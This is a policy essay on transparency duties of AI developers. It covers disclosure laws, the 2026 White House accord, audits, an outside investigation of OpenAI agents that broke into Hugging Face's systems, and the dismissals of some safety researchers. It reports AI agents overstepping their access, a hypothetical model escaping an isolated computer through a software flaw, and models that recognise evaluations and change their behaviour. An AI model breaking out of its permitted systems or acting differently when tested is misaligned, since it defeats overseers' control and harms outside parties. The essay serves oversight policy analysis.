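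Duties that would make a builder lose its lead, such as pausing for a long time or publishing its most powerful methods, can reasonably depend on what others do. The builder can still say publicly that it will slow down if certain rivals do, and what evidence would convince it that they had. If the rivals refuse, the builder loses almost nothing by having made the offer.

Competition stops being an excuse when a builder believes that its own system would probably cause a catastrophe. Beating a reckless rival protects nobody if it only brings the same disaster sooner. Amodei accepts this in principle, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

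## What the duties would require of AI developers

Competition doesn't excuse an AI developer from telling people about the risks it imposes on them. How much more it should tell them depends on what it already discloses. Developers publish a good deal about the models they sell, but much less about models that only their staff use. An internal model can be more capable than anything on sale, and it may have access to the company's computers.

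### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as where their training data came from and how they tested for dangers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

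Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the questions and added companies, such as xAI, that disclose little. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

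Most companies disclosed some results from tests of their models' abilities and dangers, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a model did well because it is capable or because its training data included the answers.

A high transparency score is not evidence of safety. Many of the points are for disclosing matters such as energy use, so IBM's 95 shows that the company is forthcoming but is little guide to how it would handle a dangerous model. Developers that release their models are not necessarily transparent. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their main models but averaged only 30.

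All these scores are for companies' publicly available flagship models. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. But according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about safety testing, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

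There is no equally settled custom for internal models. Developers publish safety policies and occasional risk reports that discuss internal use, but the public often learns about a particular internal model only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. OpenAI let the investigators describe what the model had done, but removed some details of how the company had trained and used it.

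### What governments can compel

California and New York have passed laws about the most powerful models, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| How soon must a developer report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
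| Who normally receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the authority order a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

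Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety policy, and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also assess whether their own use of a model, including one they haven't released, could cause a catastrophe. They send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see it. This is a weak form of confidential oversight, because the office can't make a company stop using a model.

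SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident quite narrowly. Most of the definition covers events that cause serious harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer may therefore not have to report an alarming test result within 15 days.

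The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to withdraw the model from the market. But the European rules mainly apply to models on the market, so they cover models used only internally much less clearly. The Commission has also had to negotiate for access. On 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, it confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to a powerful model called Mythos, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported.

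The US government relies mostly on companies' consent to review their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). An order that President Trump signed on 2 June lets companies choose whether to submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. Defense One (2026) reported that officials would use a classified process to decide which models qualify. Citizens can know that the government reviews some models, which partly satisfies Thompson's condition that a policy of secrecy should itself be public, but they may not know which models qualified.

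Trump has also tried to restrain the states. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still binds developers unless a court or Congress overrides it.

Courts can sometimes make a company disclose more than regulators can, because people who sue a company can usually demand its documents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the parties may settle before much becomes public.

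### Voluntary audits and compulsory tests

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should take four steps:

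1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

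Each company's audit reports go to its own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". That will be difficult if they don't see each other's reports.

Experts disagreed about the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Alex Pascal, who co-wrote *AGI and Democracy* and thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harms. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps, but the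 signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, so the accord could become a first draft of a law.

In December, each company promised to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each will have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027 and aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish.

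Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says that accountability requires an overseer who can observe the builder's conduct, demand explanations and impose consequences. Rost thinks the US Food and Drug Administration does all three for medical devices that use AI, since it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw its permission. Under the accord, a board committee might do all three too, but it belongs to the company, and nobody who acts for the public has the same powers.

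The compulsory testing that Amodei called for in June would come closer to the FDA's powers, though he compared it to the regulation of aircraft. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk, and developers would have to report safety incidents promptly. To limit abuse of this power, the law would let the government use it only for those four dangers and would need safeguards against political favouritism.

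Amodei's plan is much stronger than the accord, but it would only let the government block a model's deployment. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for sale, so blocking its release wouldn't have kept OpenAI from testing it. The accord, though weak, covers models in training. A law based on Amodei's plan would also need to let the government suspend a company's internal use of a model, at least after a serious incident.

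### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

How much an evaluator can contribute depends on what the company lets it see and publish. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment for the assessment.

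The extra time made a large difference. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. An evaluator who left after two days would have relied on this small sample chosen by the company. OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. They substantially expanded and revised their report each time.

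Wijk and colleagues still depended on OpenAI. They couldn't search its systems themselves or question the main model involved. They had too much material to read, so they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of it, with free credits from the company. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. To protect readers, the investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is good practice because readers can at least see where something is missing. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

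The agreed questions, which concerned what the agents had done and why, limited the investigation more than the redactions did. The investigators had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, or whether the company's planned fixes were any good. Their report therefore revealed much more about how the models had behaved than about how the company had.

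According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had wanted a full inquiry that would also examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take months and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, which is a fair defence of the August report as a beginning. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it left some matters undisclosed.

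Duball describes a later *New York Times* report, based partly on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack and that executives had pushed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, the company had placed some of the most important questions out of scope.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to control what they publish and to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. After a crash, the airline and the manufacturer help the board collect facts, but the board can subpoena evidence and writes the conclusions itself. An investigator of AI incidents could work the same way, with a separate body deciding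 which details are too dangerous to publish.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dismissals became public in October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

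NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers called the stated reasons for their firing pretexts and feared that OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied both claims. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the three said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

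In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. They warned that employees can't know what they may do if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

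Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about sensitive information while doing work that makes people safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI didn't say what the researchers had disclosed, so outsiders can't judge. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now answer evaluators more cautiously, which would make the evaluators miss things.

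*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended protections for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to address it. The list doesn't include independent evaluators such as METR. The law could add evaluators who have agreed to protect secrets, and it could let an outside arbitrator examine the evidence when a company says an employee shared too much. Companies could still punish someone who sold their training methods to a rival.

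### Why the verdict isn't enough

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She thinks companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure the danger. If she is right, an auditor who sees everything but reports only that a company's controls are adequate is giving an opinion on an unsolved scientific problem.

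She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence:

1. Companies can learn from one another. Law and rivalry make it hard for them to exchange detailed information privately, so they depend on public reports, which are usually too vague for anyone to copy a safety method.
2. Scientists outside the companies can help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but have less to gain from moving fast.
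3. Outsiders can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator has to show its evidence and methods, a company can't as easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

The last of these is the most persuasive because it partly answers who checks the auditors. If six companies each hire an auditor and every auditor approves, readers can't tell whether the controls are good or the auditors are lenient, but they could compare the six sets of evidence.

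Cotra's point about learning from rivals is sensible too, but it doesn't always require publication. A regulator could pass a monitoring method to other developers in confidence if publishing it would help an intruder avoid the monitoring. Cotra replies that companies have tried private exchange and that it is very difficult. A regulator with legal powers might do better than the companies have.

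She doesn't ask evaluators to publish everything. Her team described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't release its code or the instructions it gave the models that helped with the analysis. She also accepts that companies need to protect some trade secrets. Her proposal is close to the narrower duty of transparency.

### Company structures and public missions

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they want AI to benefit humanity, and two of them have built this aim into their legal structure. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which now controls a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that pursues social aims as well as profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has a separate trust that is supposed to protect its mission.

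In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared the three companies and found that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Training models costs so much that each company needs investors or large profits. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In Lévesque's view, the companies resolve every conflict in favour of money.

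Her conclusion seems too sweeping. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, which probably cost it some revenue. But the company was under intense public pressure at the time, and stopping a flawed product can also protect profits, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI's structure led to the halt.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an unsigned campaign website, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to control. The nonprofit added the second independent director in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline in an agreement with California's attorney general. The attorney general, a public official, thus obtained a change that the company's mission alone had not produced.

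The accord relies on a committee of directors to act on the auditors' reports. If an auditor finds a problem that would take six months to fix, even conscientious directors have to weigh fixing it against the interests of investors, and citizens may never learn how they decided.

### A model that exceeds its limits in a test

Suppose an AI company asks an unreleased model to repair software on an isolated computer, the only machine the model has permission to use. On Monday, engineers find that over the weekend the model got out through a flaw in a widely used program and read files on another of the company's machines. It didn't reach anyone outside the company. The company switches the model off but wants to run it again in two weeks because a rival is close behind.

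A full report would show intruders how to exploit the flaw and show the rival how the company trained the model. But the company can tell different people only what they need to know, and none of them needs the whole training method. The maker of the faulty program needs to know about the flaw to fix it. Outside experts need the logs to judge why the model broke out and whether it would do so again. Citizens need to know that the model broke out, how serious it was, and what the company has changed.

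The four views would handle the case roughly as follows. The time limits are only suggestions.

| View | What would the developer tell, and to whom? | How soon? | Who could order it to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against secret work | The logs to independent critics, and an account of the incident and the response to everyone | Critics within days, everyone once the flaw has a fix | Nobody, unless a separate argument justifies it. Criticism is the main safeguard |
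| For public control | Everything relevant to a regulator, and an account of the danger to citizens and legislators | The regulator within a day, citizens before the model runs again | The regulator, under a law passed by elected representatives |
| For the freedom of researchers | The finding to fellow researchers, with enough evidence to check it | Once the company has confirmed the result and the flaw has a fix | Nobody could stop the inquiry, though a court could stop work that endangers outsiders |
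| For secrecy under confidential oversight | Everything to an authorised body, including the training method if it asks. The public would learn that an incident happened and who is reviewing it | The body within a day, the public within weeks | The authorised body, on the public's behalf |
| Where all four agree | The flaw to the program's maker, a warning to anyone in danger, and the relevant evidence to competent people outside the company. No instructions for intruders | Warnings at once, evidence within weeks | No agreement |

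All four views rule out keeping the incident secret, since even defenders of researchers' freedom expect scientists to show their findings to their peers. They also rule out publishing everything on Monday afternoon, when the flaw would still be open in thousands of other companies.

They disagree more about telling the public. A defender of researchers' freedom might think a technical paper is enough, but few citizens or legislators would read it. A short public statement would give the rival little help, and legislators deciding whether developers need stricter rules would learn something important from it.

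The main disagreement is whether the company may switch the model back on in two weeks. Its engineers might have fixed the problem, but they wrongly thought the computer was sealed the first time, and they want to beat a rival. If they are wrong again, the model could reach the computers of a hospital that had no say in the experiment. Restarting the model is much more like Compton starting a reactor under a football stand than like a physicist working out equations, so freedom of inquiry is a weak defence.

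A regulator's order could be narrow, forbidding the company to run this model until outside experts had tested the new seal but letting researchers study the logs and continue other work. The order could expire after 14 days unless the regulator renewed it with reasons, and the company could appeal to a court. These limits would make it harder for a government to use a safety order to punish a company it disliked.

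The outside experts would need to do more than repeat the original test. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a model that behaves well in the second test may have recognised the test rather than become safer. The experts should therefore design some tests themselves, keep the details from the company until afterwards, and read the model's logs instead of relying on a summary.

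If the model had already reached the hospital, the company should tell the hospital immediately, without waiting to understand exactly what had happened. The hospital would need to know which machines to disconnect and whether to check patients' records. As with Olivieri's patients, a confidential report to someone else wouldn't be enough.

In December 2026 a developer in the original case might not have to tell any authority right away. The incident could fall outside California's definition, because it injured nobody and happened in a test. It might then appear only in the company's next confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the European rules are less clear about a model the company hasn't put on the market. Under the accord, the company's board committee would hear about the incident, and an external auditor might too. The law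 could therefore require less than people who hold any of the four views would accept.

Like a duty to publish dangers, a stricter duty to report them could discourage companies from looking for them, especially if every report led to a fine. Compulsory testing of the kind Amodei proposes would help counter this.

American aviation offers another partial solution. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. A regulator could similarly waive the fine when a developer promptly and honestly reports that a model exceeded its limits, but keep the model switched off until the developer fixes the problem.
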